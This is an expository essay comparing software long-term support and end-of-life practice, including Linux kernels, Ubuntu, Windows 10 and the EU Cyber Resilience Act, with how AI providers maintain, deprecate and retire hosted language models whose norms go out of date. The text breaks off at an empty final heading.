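# Software end-of-life and long-term support as precedents for maintaining AI models

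## Software maintenance, language models and outdated norms

Software maintenance is the work people do on a program after it goes into use. They fix faults, adapt it to new machines and laws, and add what users ask for. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidance on Software Maintenance* (1983) reports that US federal managers estimated that maintenance took 60 to 70 per cent of their application software resources. Over the decades, suppliers have settled on customs such as publishing an end date for support and issuing small updates that fix one fault and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

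A language model is an unusual program, but like other software it stays in use after its developers have finished it. People ask it how to word a condolence letter, whether a joke is acceptable at work, or what to call a group of people. Its answers reflect the social and moral standards of the time when it was built. Software maintenance is the closest established practice for looking after such a system as it ages.

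### Versions and the types of maintenance

A version of a program is a fixed state of its code, usually numbered, that the supplier releases to users. Every copy contains the same instructions. A ten-year-old copy on a ten-year-old machine does what it did when it was new, because code does not wear out. Godfrey and German (2008) point out in *The Past, Present, and Future of Software Evolution* that maintaining a physical machine often means replacing worn parts, while software is changed because people are dissatisfied with the system as it stands. Software maintenance therefore alters the design, unlike fitting a new bearing to a machine.

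Burton Swanson's *The Dimensions of Maintenance* (1976) divided software maintenance into three types, and the field still uses his names for them. Corrective maintenance fixes departures from the specification, the statement of what a system should do, as when a payroll program miscalculates overtime. Adaptive maintenance changes a system because its surroundings have changed, as when the payroll program has to run on a new operating system. Perfective maintenance improves a program that already does what it should, for instance by making it faster or easier to use.

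Repair may be the smaller part of software maintenance. In a survey published in 1978, Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins found that 17.4 per cent of maintenance effort was corrective, 18.2 per cent adaptive and 60.3 per cent perfective. In *Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, Schach and colleagues (2003) compared those figures with later data and found far more corrective work, so the proportions are uncertain. They are hard to establish partly because Swanson's types depend on the developer's intention, as Godfrey and German note, so the same edit can be classified differently depending on why it was made.

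The boundaries between the types have also shifted. Godfrey and German limit adaptive maintenance to changes in the technical infrastructure. The National Bureau of Standards included changes in "rules, laws, and regulations", but classed changes in user requirements as perfective maintenance. The current international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), adds a broader distinction between corrections, which bring software up to requirements already defined, and enhancements, which implement new ones. It normally classes adaptive work as enhancement, though a note allows such work to count as correction when the software's environment has already changed and the software has fallen behind.

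A changed social norm does not clearly fit this scheme. It resembles a changed law because it comes from outside the program and the supplier cannot control it. It also resembles a changed user requirement, since no legislature passes it and it has no effective date.

### Why programs age

Meir Lehman, who studied IBM's programming process in the late 1960s, gave the best-known account of why maintenance never ends. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (Colyer, 2020) summarises his 1980 paper, which sorts programs into three types by their relation to the world. A formal specification completely defines an S-program, and a programmer can in principle prove it correct. A P-program tackles a real-world problem that nobody can state precisely, so people judge it by how well its results work. An E-program mechanises a human or social activity. Once installed, it becomes part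 of the world it models, and its use can change that world. Proof means less for an E-program because satisfying the specification is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be useful.

Lehman drew his law of continuing change from this. In the 1980 wording, which Rickard reproduces in *Laws of Software Evolution*, a program that people use and that reflects some outside reality must keep changing or it "becomes progressively less useful". The process continues until replacing the program costs less than changing it further.

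*Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, a later paper by Lehman, explains the mechanism most clearly. A program must have boundaries but the world has none, so its builders make assumptions, some deliberate and some unnoticed, about the task, the machine and human behaviour. Those assumptions may all be sound on the day of release, but more of them fail as the world changes, and no one can foresee what will happen when the running program depends on one that no longer holds. Users also come to expect higher quality as they get to know the product and see alternatives, so the same code seems worse to them.

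Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, followed one financial transaction system through 21 releases, in data covering five years. It grew from 977 modules to 2,699, and its suppliers often had to make the major releases for standardisation or legal reasons. The statistical evidence for the laws is thin. Lehman conceded that even the best case offered only some twenty data points, and that intuition had influenced the choice of the word "law". Godfrey and German report that later studies of the Linux kernel found growth that seems to break three of the eight laws, those on self-regulation, steady work rate and steady release content. The comparison with language models depends only on the law of continuing change, which is not one of those three.

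David Parnas argued in *Software Aging* (1994) that software products age, from two causes. He anticipated the objection that this is nonsense because software is mathematics, and a theorem that was correct 200 years ago will be correct tomorrow. He agreed about the mathematics but considered it irrelevant to whether software products age.

He called one cause "lack of movement", by which a program ages even though nobody has touched it. The first program he built, in 1960, had enthusiastic users. It would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would want it because people now expect more.

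The other cause is "ignorant surgery". A designer usually starts from a simple concept, and someone who knows it can find the sections of code that a change has to touch. Maintainers who do not know the concept make changes that contradict it. Readers then have to know both the original design rules and the exceptions to them, and after many such changes even the designers no longer understand the product. The program also becomes less reliable, and Parnas recalls early observers who documented cases in which each corrected error introduced, on average, more than one new error. Owners who keep changing a program to avoid the first kind of ageing therefore risk this second kind.

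### How a language model gets its behaviour, and keeps it

A language model produces text by repeatedly calculating which word fragment is likely to come next, using a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The collection ends at a cutoff date, so the weights reflect what people had written by then about chemistry, table manners or divorce, but nothing written later. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a baseline state from which all later adaptation departs.

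Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, whether or not the continuation is helpful or decent. Developers therefore train it further towards the conduct they want, and they call this further training alignment. In the *Taxonomy*, alignment means steering outputs towards human values, preferences and institutional guidelines, typically by rewarding answers that people prefer or that satisfy rules which "encode normative expectations about appropriate responses". Those preferences and rules come from particular people at a particular time. A model's norms therefore reflect at least two dates, the cutoff of the pretraining text and the time of the later judgements, and a user cannot infer the second from the first.

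Another influence is the system prompt, a text that whoever deploys the model places before each conversation, with instructions on tone, subject matter or the current date. It does not change the weights, and the model processes it afresh each time. *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (Andrikopoulos, 2026) compares the layers of a language-model system to the frozen silicon, firmware and stored configuration of the machines that systems engineers already run. It also lists where the comparison breaks down. Unlike ordinary configuration, which determines what a machine does, a language model's configuration binds only probabilistically, so the model may follow an instruction in most runs and ignore it in others.

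After release, a model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again, so conversation does not change them. A user's correction becomes part of that conversation's text and may well improve the next answer, but Andrikopoulos observes that such corrections are usually lost when the session ends and the same class of error returns. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of systems in which a model carries out tasks over many steps, makes a similar distinction. In one trial it reviews, guidance injected into a running task could get the system past a fault, but the test for recovery covered only the next 15 steps. It would take separate measurements to show whether the whole task succeeds and whether the fault returns in later runs. Corrective and adaptive maintenance, by contrast, make changes that persist from one session to the next.

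Developers can maintain an AI system without changing its model's weights. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a method for maintaining business agents that leaves the underlying model unchanged and revises only the agent's "skill bank", a store of skills that the agent draws on while it works. Each revision has to avoid regressions, which are failures in things that worked before the update. Methods for changing the behaviour of the released model itself range from small edits of the weights to full retraining, and they have their own difficulties.

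Who can do any of this depends on how the developer distributes the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can rewrite the system prompt, train the model further, replace it with a newer version or stop serving it, and users have no copy of their own to keep using. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer can publish an improved version but cannot change the copies already on other people's machines. Those copies will behave as they did when they were downloaded, as long as nobody alters them.

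### Normative staleness

A norm is a shared standard for what people may say or do, including conventions of wording as well as moral judgements. Normative staleness is the gap between the norms reflected in a fixed model's outputs and those its users now hold.

Outdated norms differ from outdated facts. Suppose a town elects a new mayor a month after a model's cutoff, and the model gives the old name when asked who the mayor is. The election result settles the matter. Now suppose a manager asks the same model whether it is all right to message staff at ten at night about the next day's work, and the model answers that a polite message is fine. At the time of training, most people in that office would have agreed, but six years later they regard such messages as an intrusion. The advice has become outdated, yet it contains no name or number that a newer record would correct.

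Giving a model new facts does not necessarily close the gap. A system prompt can supply the new mayor's name, and a search tool can find facts about norms, such as a survey in which office workers object to late messages. But a model might summarise that survey accurately and still draft the ten o'clock message without comment in the next conversation.

The gap depends on who uses the model, so the same answer may be outdated in one office and ordinary in another nearby. The definition implies only that the older and newer norms have diverged, not that the newer one is better. A model whose norms never matched those of its users has had a different fault since release, even if the complaints about it sound the same.

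Both of Parnas's causes have counterparts here. A model left alone ages through lack of movement, because its users change while its weights and abilities stay the same. Lehman's explanation also fits, since he thought programs contain assumptions about human behaviour, among other things. Some of a programmer's assumptions are in a particular line of code or a design document, where a maintainer may find them, but a model's assumptions about late-night messages are somewhere in its weights, and nobody wrote them down. Like Lehman's E-programs, a widely used model may also affect the world it reflects, if people adopt its wording and advice.

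Repeated retraining can damage a model in much the same way that ignorant surgery damages software. Parnas's maintainers did damage because they did not know the original design concept. A developer retraining a model has no comparable concept to consult, because training arranged the weights without a designer's plan. Further training aimed at one kind of answer can disturb others. The *Taxonomy* lists a mild form of this as an ordinary drawback of specialising a model for one task, since performance may decline on inputs far from that task even as accuracy on it improves. After several rounds of training aimed at conduct, a model's behaviour depends on the original text, the early judgements and a series of later corrections, and it may be hard to tell which of them accounts for a given answer.

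Software suppliers have faced this choice for decades. Their compromises include support periods, and backports that bring a fix to an old version without the new features. They developed these for faults that someone could describe as departures from a specification, and for outside changes, such as a new operating system or tax law, that usually came with a date. It is an open question which parts of software maintenance apply when a norm becomes outdated.

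## Long-term support and end of support in software

Most software suppliers release new versions faster than their customers want to install them, and they cannot repair every old version indefinitely. They usually set a support period for each version, during which they promise to fix faults. After the end of support, also called end of life, that version gets no more fixes, though installed copies still run. Long-term support (LTS) is a promise to keep one version working and secure for years while changing it as little as possible.

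### How a fix reaches an old version

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems, publish a new version every nine or ten weeks. Most versions get about two months of active support, according to It's FOSS's *Your Linux LTS Kernel Will Be Supported Longer Than You Thought*. A few become "longterm" kernels. The Linux Kernel Archives' *Active kernel releases* lists what guides the developers' choice, including major new features, demand from device makers and commercial distributors, and how much work the maintainers can take on.

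A longterm kernel gets no new features. When someone finds a fault, developers first fix it in the newest code. A maintainer then checks whether the old version has the same fault and whether it is serious, because only important fixes go into a longterm kernel. If both are true, the maintainer backports the fix by adapting it to the older code. After testing, the backport reaches users in a small numbered update.

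The repair of the Heartbleed fault in April 2014 followed this pattern. OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt traffic, had a feature in which one computer sends another a short message, states its length and gets the same message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, possibly including passwords. In version 1.0.1g, the OpenSSL developers added a check that discards any message whose stated length does not match its real length.

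Ubuntu 12.04 LTS, an operating system built on Linux, contained the older OpenSSL 1.0.1. Canonical, the company that publishes Ubuntu, added the length check to its existing 1.0.1 package and shipped that instead of moving users to 1.0.1g. Computers that sent messages with correctly stated lengths got the same replies before and after the update.

Backports can also go wrong, because a fix may depend on something the old version lacks. In late 2023, maintainers backported a repair for ext4, a widely used file system, to Linux 6.1. The repair worked in the newest kernel, but it relied on an earlier change elsewhere in the kernel that 6.1 had never received. The updated 6.1 kernel could corrupt users' files, which led the Debian project, which distributes another Linux-based operating system, to delay a release that December. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often backports fail, but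 it shows that even a few lines of correct code may not work without the code around them.

Maintainers also deliberately leave some faults unfixed. Canonical (2025) backports fixes for critical and high-severity security flaws to its LTS versions, but only for selected medium-severity ones. A fully supported system can therefore still contain less serious known flaws.

### Support periods for Linux, Ubuntu and Windows 10

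Support periods vary widely, even among operating systems. The current dates below come from The Linux Kernel Archives, Canonical's *Ubuntu release cycle* and Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*.

| Version | Released | Standard support ends | Extended support ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 6.12 | November 2024 | December 2028 | No separate scheme |
| Ubuntu 24.04 LTS | April 2024 | May 2029 | May 2034, or May 2039 with an add-on |
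| Windows 10 | July 2015 | 14 October 2025 | 12 October 2027 for consumers |

Some of these dates have changed. In 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the longterm kernels with Sasha Levin, moved the end of life of Linux 6.12 from December 2026 to December 2028 and extended support for versions 6.6 and 6.18 by one year each. He said he based the extensions on discussions with companies, other groups and Levin. It's FOSS reports that in 2023 the kernel project cut its usual support period from six years to two, mainly because of burnout. Many contributors were working unpaid and had to deal with large numbers of bugs found by automated testing tools.

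A new longterm kernel now usually starts with a projected support period of two years, which the developers extend if enough of the industry is interested in helping. Companies that build products on an old kernel therefore have a reason to contribute, since they would otherwise have to retest their products on a newer one.

Canonical sells the later years of Ubuntu support directly. Ubuntu LTS versions get five years of standard security maintenance for the main collection of packages only. The Ubuntu Pro subscription, which is free for personal use on up to five machines, extends coverage to ten years and to thousands of additional packages. An add-on to Ubuntu Pro, at a 50 per cent premium, covers years eleven to fifteen. Canonical introduced the add-on in 2024 with two extra years and lengthened it to five in November 2025, so Ubuntu 14.04 now has support until April 2029.

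Customers for such old versions are often in regulated industries or depend on particular hardware. Upgrading may break compatibility with other equipment or require a new certification, so Canonical offers the add-on to give them several more years to plan the move.

Microsoft's scheme for Windows 10 provides critical and important security updates, but no other fixes, new features or technical support. Consumers can enrol by syncing their PC settings at no extra cost, redeeming 1,000 of the company's reward points, or paying $30. Businesses pay $61 for the first year, $122 for the second and $244 for the third, according to Techyes' *Microsoft windows 10 extended security updates consumer pricing* (2024). Lehman thought people would keep changing a program until replacing it became cheaper, and a price that doubles every year brings that point closer.

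Microsoft's program of extra Windows 10 security updates for consumers was due to end on 13 October 2026. In June 2026, Microsoft extended it by a year at no charge to users (Bowden, 2026, *Microsoft quietly extends Windows 10's extra security updates program for free*). Trebilcock and Morgan, in *Windows 10 is now ending security support in October 2027*, estimate that about 21 million people in the UK own and use a Windows 10 PC, and note that some of these PCs cannot run Windows 11.

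The end-of-support date for a software version depends on how many people still use that version, how hard it is for them to switch, and whether anyone will maintain it or pay for its maintenance. The date can therefore move earlier or later, and a customer who plans around it is relying on the supplier's staffing and commercial interests as well as on the published promise.

### The EU's minimum support period

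The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) turns part of this custom into a legal duty. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. Some reporting duties began in September 2026, but most of the Act's duties begin on 11 December 2027. The European Commission adopted guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance gives the Commission's interpretation but is not legally binding.

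Under the Act, manufacturers must set a support period during which they deal with security flaws. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, taking account of reasonable user expectations and the nature of the product. It must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter, as with a contact-tracing app needed only during a pandemic, an example given in the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at its start). The recitals also list operating systems among the products that people may use for more than five years and that should have longer support. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the Commission treats five years as a minimum, not a default.

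Manufacturers must tell buyers the month and year in which support ends. They must provide free security updates during the support period and, where technically feasible, keep them separate from updates that change what the product does. The European Union's stated reason, in the recitals, is that users should not have to install new functions just to get the latest security fixes. Linux maintainers follow the same principle when they keep new features out of a longterm kernel.

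The Act does not, however, require manufacturers to offer LTS in the Linux sense. A manufacturer may stop fixing an older version if its users can move to the latest one free of charge and without additional costs. The guidance, as Lewis Silkin quotes it, counts "mandatory purchases of new hardware" as an additional cost, but not the ordinary burdens of updating. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, included staff time, routine testing and adjustments to settings among those ordinary burdens.

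That rule would matter greatly for language models. A company that has spent months checking how a model answers its customers could receive a free replacement that answers differently. If the switch required no new equipment, the cost of checking the replacement might count as routine testing. The manufacturer could then meet its duty to provide security fixes without preserving the version the company relied on.

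### When an update makes a new product

The Act also defines when an updated product counts as a new one. A change is a "substantial modification" if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements, or if it alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. The manufacturer must then assess the changed parts and place the product on the market again. Anyone else who makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's duties, but only for the modified part if the change does not affect the security of the whole product.

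Even a small update can be a substantial modification. The European Commission's March draft gives the example of a "remember me" option, which keeps users logged in but stores their login credentials on the device, where a thief might get them. If the manufacturer had not considered that risk, the update is a substantial modification. Adding group chats to a messaging app is a larger change, but it may not be a substantial modification if the manufacturer foresaw group chats and assessed their risks before the first release.

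In another example from the draft, a manufacturer sells a dashboard that displays data from industrial machines, and later issues a version that can restart the machines and change their settings. This is a substantial modification because it changes the product's purpose from monitoring the machines to controlling them.

Security fixes usually do not count as substantial modifications. The adopted guidance, as quoted by Lewis Silkin, extends this to security updates with "significant technical changes", provided that they neither alter the intended purpose nor introduce new cybersecurity risks. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* adds that the Commission amended its draft to clarify that a security update can still count as a substantial modification if it increases an existing risk in a way the manufacturer did not foresee. The firm also reports a new section under which the manufacturer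 must reassess the support period after a substantial modification, though the period does not automatically restart or lengthen.

### Whether the Act covers an AI model

Whether the Act covers an AI model depends largely on where the software runs. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the adopted guidance limits the Act to software that users obtain and run on their own systems. The Act covers an app installed on a phone but generally not a web application opened in a browser, so a chatbot on a website would usually fall outside it.

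The Act could cover a hosted model that people use through an installed chat app. It covers a product's "remote data processing", meaning processing done elsewhere that the manufacturer designed, or took responsibility for designing, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. When an app sends every question to its maker's own model, the model's processing seems to meet that description, since the app could not answer without it. On this reading, the Act could apply to a model when people use it through the app but not when they use it in a browser.

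Many manufacturers add another company's model to their own products. The consultancy Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Commission distinguishes a manufacturer's own remote processing from outside services and third-party components, on which the manufacturer must carry out due diligence. The law firm CMS argues in *AI in every product* that it makes little legal difference whether a business adds AI through a provider's paid interface or uses a publicly available model. Either way, a toy maker, for example, remains responsible for the security of a talking toy.

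Open-weight models are harder to classify because the Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". Under the Commission's draft guidance, computer code generally means either instructions that a processor executes directly or source code in a programming language. A file of weights needs another program to read it, so it is unclear whether the file alone is software. A download that also includes the program for running the model does contain computer code.

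Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's duties do not apply to free and open-source software that its publisher does not supply commercially. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* gives the community-maintained Linux kernel as an example of software the Act does not cover, and a paid enterprise version of Linux as an example of software it does. A company that gave a model away but used it to earn money from another service could be covered, if the model qualified as software at all.

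The European Union expected the Act to apply to some AI. Its recitals cover products that are also high-risk AI systems under the separate AI Act, and call for manufacturers to consider attacks such as data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. The Commission has left the question of how the two laws relate to possible later guidance, according to Orrick.

Even where the Act applies, its support period concerns cybersecurity. A model may be secure against every known attack and still recommend the ten o'clock message to staff, so its manufacturer could meet the five-year duty in full without revising that advice.

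If the manufacturer did retrain the model to advise against late messages, the product's purpose would still be to help people with their writing. The update would be a substantial modification only if the retraining affected the product's compliance with the security requirements, for instance by making the model easier to trick into revealing private data. The manufacturer would need to check for such side effects. An update that let the model block late messages on its own would change the product's purpose, because it would turn a writing aid into a system that controls what staff can send, much as the dashboard came to control the machines.

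### What long-term support for a model would have to promise

A provider that wanted to offer long-term support for a language model would first have to define the version it was promising to preserve. That version would have to include the weights, the system prompt, and any filters or other programs that alter what users receive. Rewriting the system prompt could change the tone and content of the answers even if the weights stayed the same.

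An LTS promise for a hosted model would also have to include continued service until a stated date, so the provider would pay for the computers as well as the fixes. A copy of Ubuntu 14.04 runs on its owner's machine whether or not Canonical does anything, so Canonical promises only to supply fixes. A promise of fixes would also be enough for an open-weight model.

The provider would then need to state which faults it would fix. Canonical can sort security flaws by severity and say which classes will get backported fixes. A model provider could make a similar list for security flaws, but it would have to decide separately whether to include outdated norms. If it included them, it would also have to say who decides that a norm is outdated, and for which users. If it promised only to fix "faults", both sides could disagree about whether the late-message advice was one.

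Finally, customers would want some assurance that everything else had stayed the same. Canonical's engineers can point to the lines they changed in OpenSSL, but a provider that retrains a model may change a great many parameters at once, and customers would learn nothing useful from a list of them. The provider would have to compare the model's answers before and after the update on a large set of questions, and say how much variation it would accept. Even then, customers would have assurance only about the kinds of question tested.

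These terms could make an LTS promise for a model precise. The promise would be harder to keep for norms, because LTS relies on separating a fix from other changes. The ext4 incident shows that this can fail even with ordinary code, and it is technically harder with models. Some of the difficulty would remain even if a provider could edit a model perfectly. Advice about late messages is connected with advice about weekend telephone calls, the deadline a manager may reasonably set, and whether an employee who replied the next morning owes an apology. Changing only the answer about messages would leave the model inconsistent, but changing all of them would be a broad revision, and somebody would have to decide where it stopped.

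LTS providers also assume that customers want everything except the fault to stay the same. This is usually a safe assumption for security flaws. The Heartbleed fix, for example, changed only how software handled messages with a false length, so honest users lost nothing. But an update to a model's norms changes the kind of behaviour that LTS customers pay to keep stable. The manager who asks about the ten o'clock message is an ordinary user with an ordinary question, and the update succeeds only if that manager gets a different answer.

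Customers would disagree about whether they wanted the update. A company that had approved a model's answers for public use might refuse any change of tone until it had retested them. Another might find the old answers embarrassing and want the update at once. Few legitimate customers would want to keep a flaw that leaks passwords, but an employer could sincerely believe that polite late messages are acceptable and prefer the model as it was.

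A provider could avoid the dispute by limiting LTS to security, as Microsoft does for Windows 10. Longer support would then allow a larger gap between the model's norms and current ones. Ubuntu 14.04 will still have support in 2029, fifteen years after its release, which may be what a factory or hospital needs from an operating system. A language model supported on the same terms would still be giving advice in its fifteenth year by the standards of its first, even if its provider had kept every promise. Security-only support would not slow this kind of ageing, which Parnas attributed to lack of movement.

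AI providers could also separate changes to norms from security fixes, as software vendors do with functional updates. A provider could describe what each change was meant to alter and let customers decline it without losing security fixes. Companies could then test a change before adopting it, or keep the existing version if they wanted stability. But the customer who chooses is often not the person affected by the model's answers. If an employer declined the update on late messages, it would keep the model it had approved, and its staff would keep receiving those messages.

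## How hosted AI models are retired

A Windows 10 PC still runs after its last security update, with any remaining flaws left unfixed. When a hosted language model reaches its retirement date, the provider stops serving it and users can no longer access it. A downloaded open-weight model keeps running, like the PC, but it never had an update channel through which its developer could send fixes.

Outdated behaviour lasts as long as anyone runs the old software or the downloaded weights. The provider of a hosted model chooses when to retire it, and retirement removes the model's outdated norms along with everything else about it.

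### Lifecycle states and notice periods

Providers use the word "deprecation" for the announcement that a model will be retired. A deprecated model still works but usually has an end date. OpenAI classifies its models as active, deprecated or shutdown. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds a legacy state, for models that the company may deprecate later. Microsoft, which sells access to many companies' models through its Foundry service, also has a preview stage for experimental models. When Microsoft deprecates a model, existing customers can keep using it but new customers cannot start. After a model is retired, a program that requests it gets an error.

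OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Image generators and specialised variants, such as those adapted for coding, get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. In some cases, a customer can keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

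Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It also publishes an earliest expected retirement date for each active model, usually about a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027.

Under its rules as of May 2026, Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead. It sends customers a notice at least 60 days before that date and grants no extensions. It names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, normally more than a year after announcing the date, reasoning that a better candidate might appear after an earlier choice.

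Microsoft also upgrades many customers automatically. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1. Applications kept working without any action from the customer, but their answers came from a different model. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but their applications then stop working on the retirement date.

The same model can end on different dates in different products. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but will serve it to developers until 14 January 2027. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its Copilot coding assistant less than a month's notice of the model's removal on 1 June. The six-month rule covers developers who use OpenAI's programming interface directly but does not bind companies that build products on it.

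### How long hosted models stay in service

The date in a version's name is a good guide to when service began. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 is dated 5 August 2025, and Anthropic retired it on 5 August 2026, after twelve months of service. The table gives the same calculation for other models served on each provider's own interface. The three OpenAI shutdowns are still to come.

| Version | Date in its name | Retirement | Time in service |
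|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
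| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

None of these models comes close to the five years of security support that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act normally requires. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company retires old models to make room for new ones because the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number served.

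### Two changes in notice

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice, half of what it promises for generally available models. None of the four is a preview or resembles the specialised variants that OpenAI lists as examples. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out the same mismatch. OpenAI gave no reason. Unless it had a safety or compliance concern that it did not mention, it broke its own rule. Two weeks earlier it had given GPT-5.1 the full six months, so it had not abandoned the rule altogether. One user started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the January shutdown "without required notice".

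Anthropic has reduced the minimum notice it promises before retiring a model. In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months for publicly released models, except the little-used Claude 1 family, which had a 60-day minimum. The 60-day minimum now applies to all publicly released models. The company's record of past retirements shows that its practice changed around mid-2025. It gave just over six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025, but 76 days for the Claude Sonnet 3.5 models that August. Most notices since then have been between 60 and 62 days. Recent retirements comply with the current rule, but a customer who chose a Claude model in 2024 because of the six-month promise would have been wrong to rely on it.

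Between August and November 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also added image generators to the categories of models that get only three months' notice. In November, the company gave three months' notice for its image model gpt-image-2. Providers set these rules and can change them, as the Linux maintainers do with end-of-life dates.

### Whether a version changes while it is in service

Anthropic told developers in 2025 that its dated model snapshots "do not change" and recommended them for finished products. The company now says in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration of any existing model ID, so an improved version gets a new ID. Microsoft says the weights of its generally available models are fixed. It patches the software that runs them when someone finds a security flaw, but says these patches do not affect the models' outputs.

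Model names without dates are less reliable for identifying a fixed version. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. Anthropic's older undated names pointed to whichever snapshot was newest, but since the 4.6 generation, each undated name has also referred to a single fixed version.

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights on a provider's servers, so they mostly have to trust what the provider tells them. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) caution in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* that a provider may silently update a model without changing its name.

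If the providers' statements are accurate, a dated hosted model offers the stability of long-term support, which customers who have tested it want, but no fixes to its answers. A provider that has promised not to alter a version cannot correct, for example, that version's advice about messaging staff at ten at night. It can put the correction in a later version, and the customer can add an instruction to the system prompt in the meantime. Anthropic defines a legacy model as one that "will no longer receive updates", but it also says that it does not update the weights of active versions.

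### What happens to applications when a model is retired

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured how developers respond to retirements. Kim searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved changes to a program, each with a short message describing it) that mentioned a retired model and a word such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

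Of those 3,933 commits, 72 per cent came after the shutdown date. Two people checked a sample of 300 matched commits by hand and agreed that only 62 per cent actually moved away from a retired model. Many of the rest just updated a list of models. False matches were more common before shutdown than after, and once Kim corrected for this, his estimate of the share of moves made after shutdown rose to 82 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 79 to 84.

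The checkers classed 40 per cent of the real migrations after shutdown as repairs to a working product and 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, so the 82 per cent figure doesn't mean that 82 per cent of applications broke. Some applications may not have been in use, and some developers may have stopped using the model earlier and tidied the code later. The search also missed developers who changed models without naming the old one in the message, and those who never changed.

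Some failures were hard to notice. A program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" for every input, because its developer had written code that hid the error caused by the model's retirement. In the hand-checked sample, about 8 per cent of real migrations involved a silent failure.

Longer notice seems to help. Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. After adjustment, 89 per cent of migrations from Anthropic's models came late, with 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and only 13 per cent of those migrations came late. But developers had to rewrite code for that retirement, which may have led them to plan ahead regardless of the notice. Results were less encouraging for four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, where the late share ranged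 from 59 to 97 per cent. There is therefore stronger evidence for extending notice from two months to a year than for extending it to six months.

The work needed to move to a successor model depends on how the developer has used the old one. Applications that only send prompts needed a median of six new lines of code, while those that used a fine-tuned model, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, needed 693. The larger figure is a rough guide because it comes from 62 commits. Fine-tuned models require more work because fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a particular base model, and the result cannot be transferred to the successor.

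Fine-tuning is also one of the few ways a customer can change a hosted model's norms for its own use. A charity might fine-tune GPT-4o on letters its staff have approved, so that the model addresses bereaved families in the way the charity thinks right. OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on the same day as the original. From 6 January 2027, it will also stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform, so the charity could not repeat the work there on a newer model. Microsoft's May schedule is more generous and allows customers to run fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o until October 2027.

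Few developers appear to check how the successor behaves. In 93 per cent of the migrations whose files Kim examined, the developer added no code layer for switching between models and mostly just replaced the old model's name. Only 4.5 per cent of the commit messages mentioned a set of tests for comparing results, though some developers may have tested without saying so. Even with testing, some regressions are likely. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said it was impossible to prevent them for every use, especially where developers had tuned their prompts to the older model's quirks (quoted in Willison 2025).

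### What users and researchers lose

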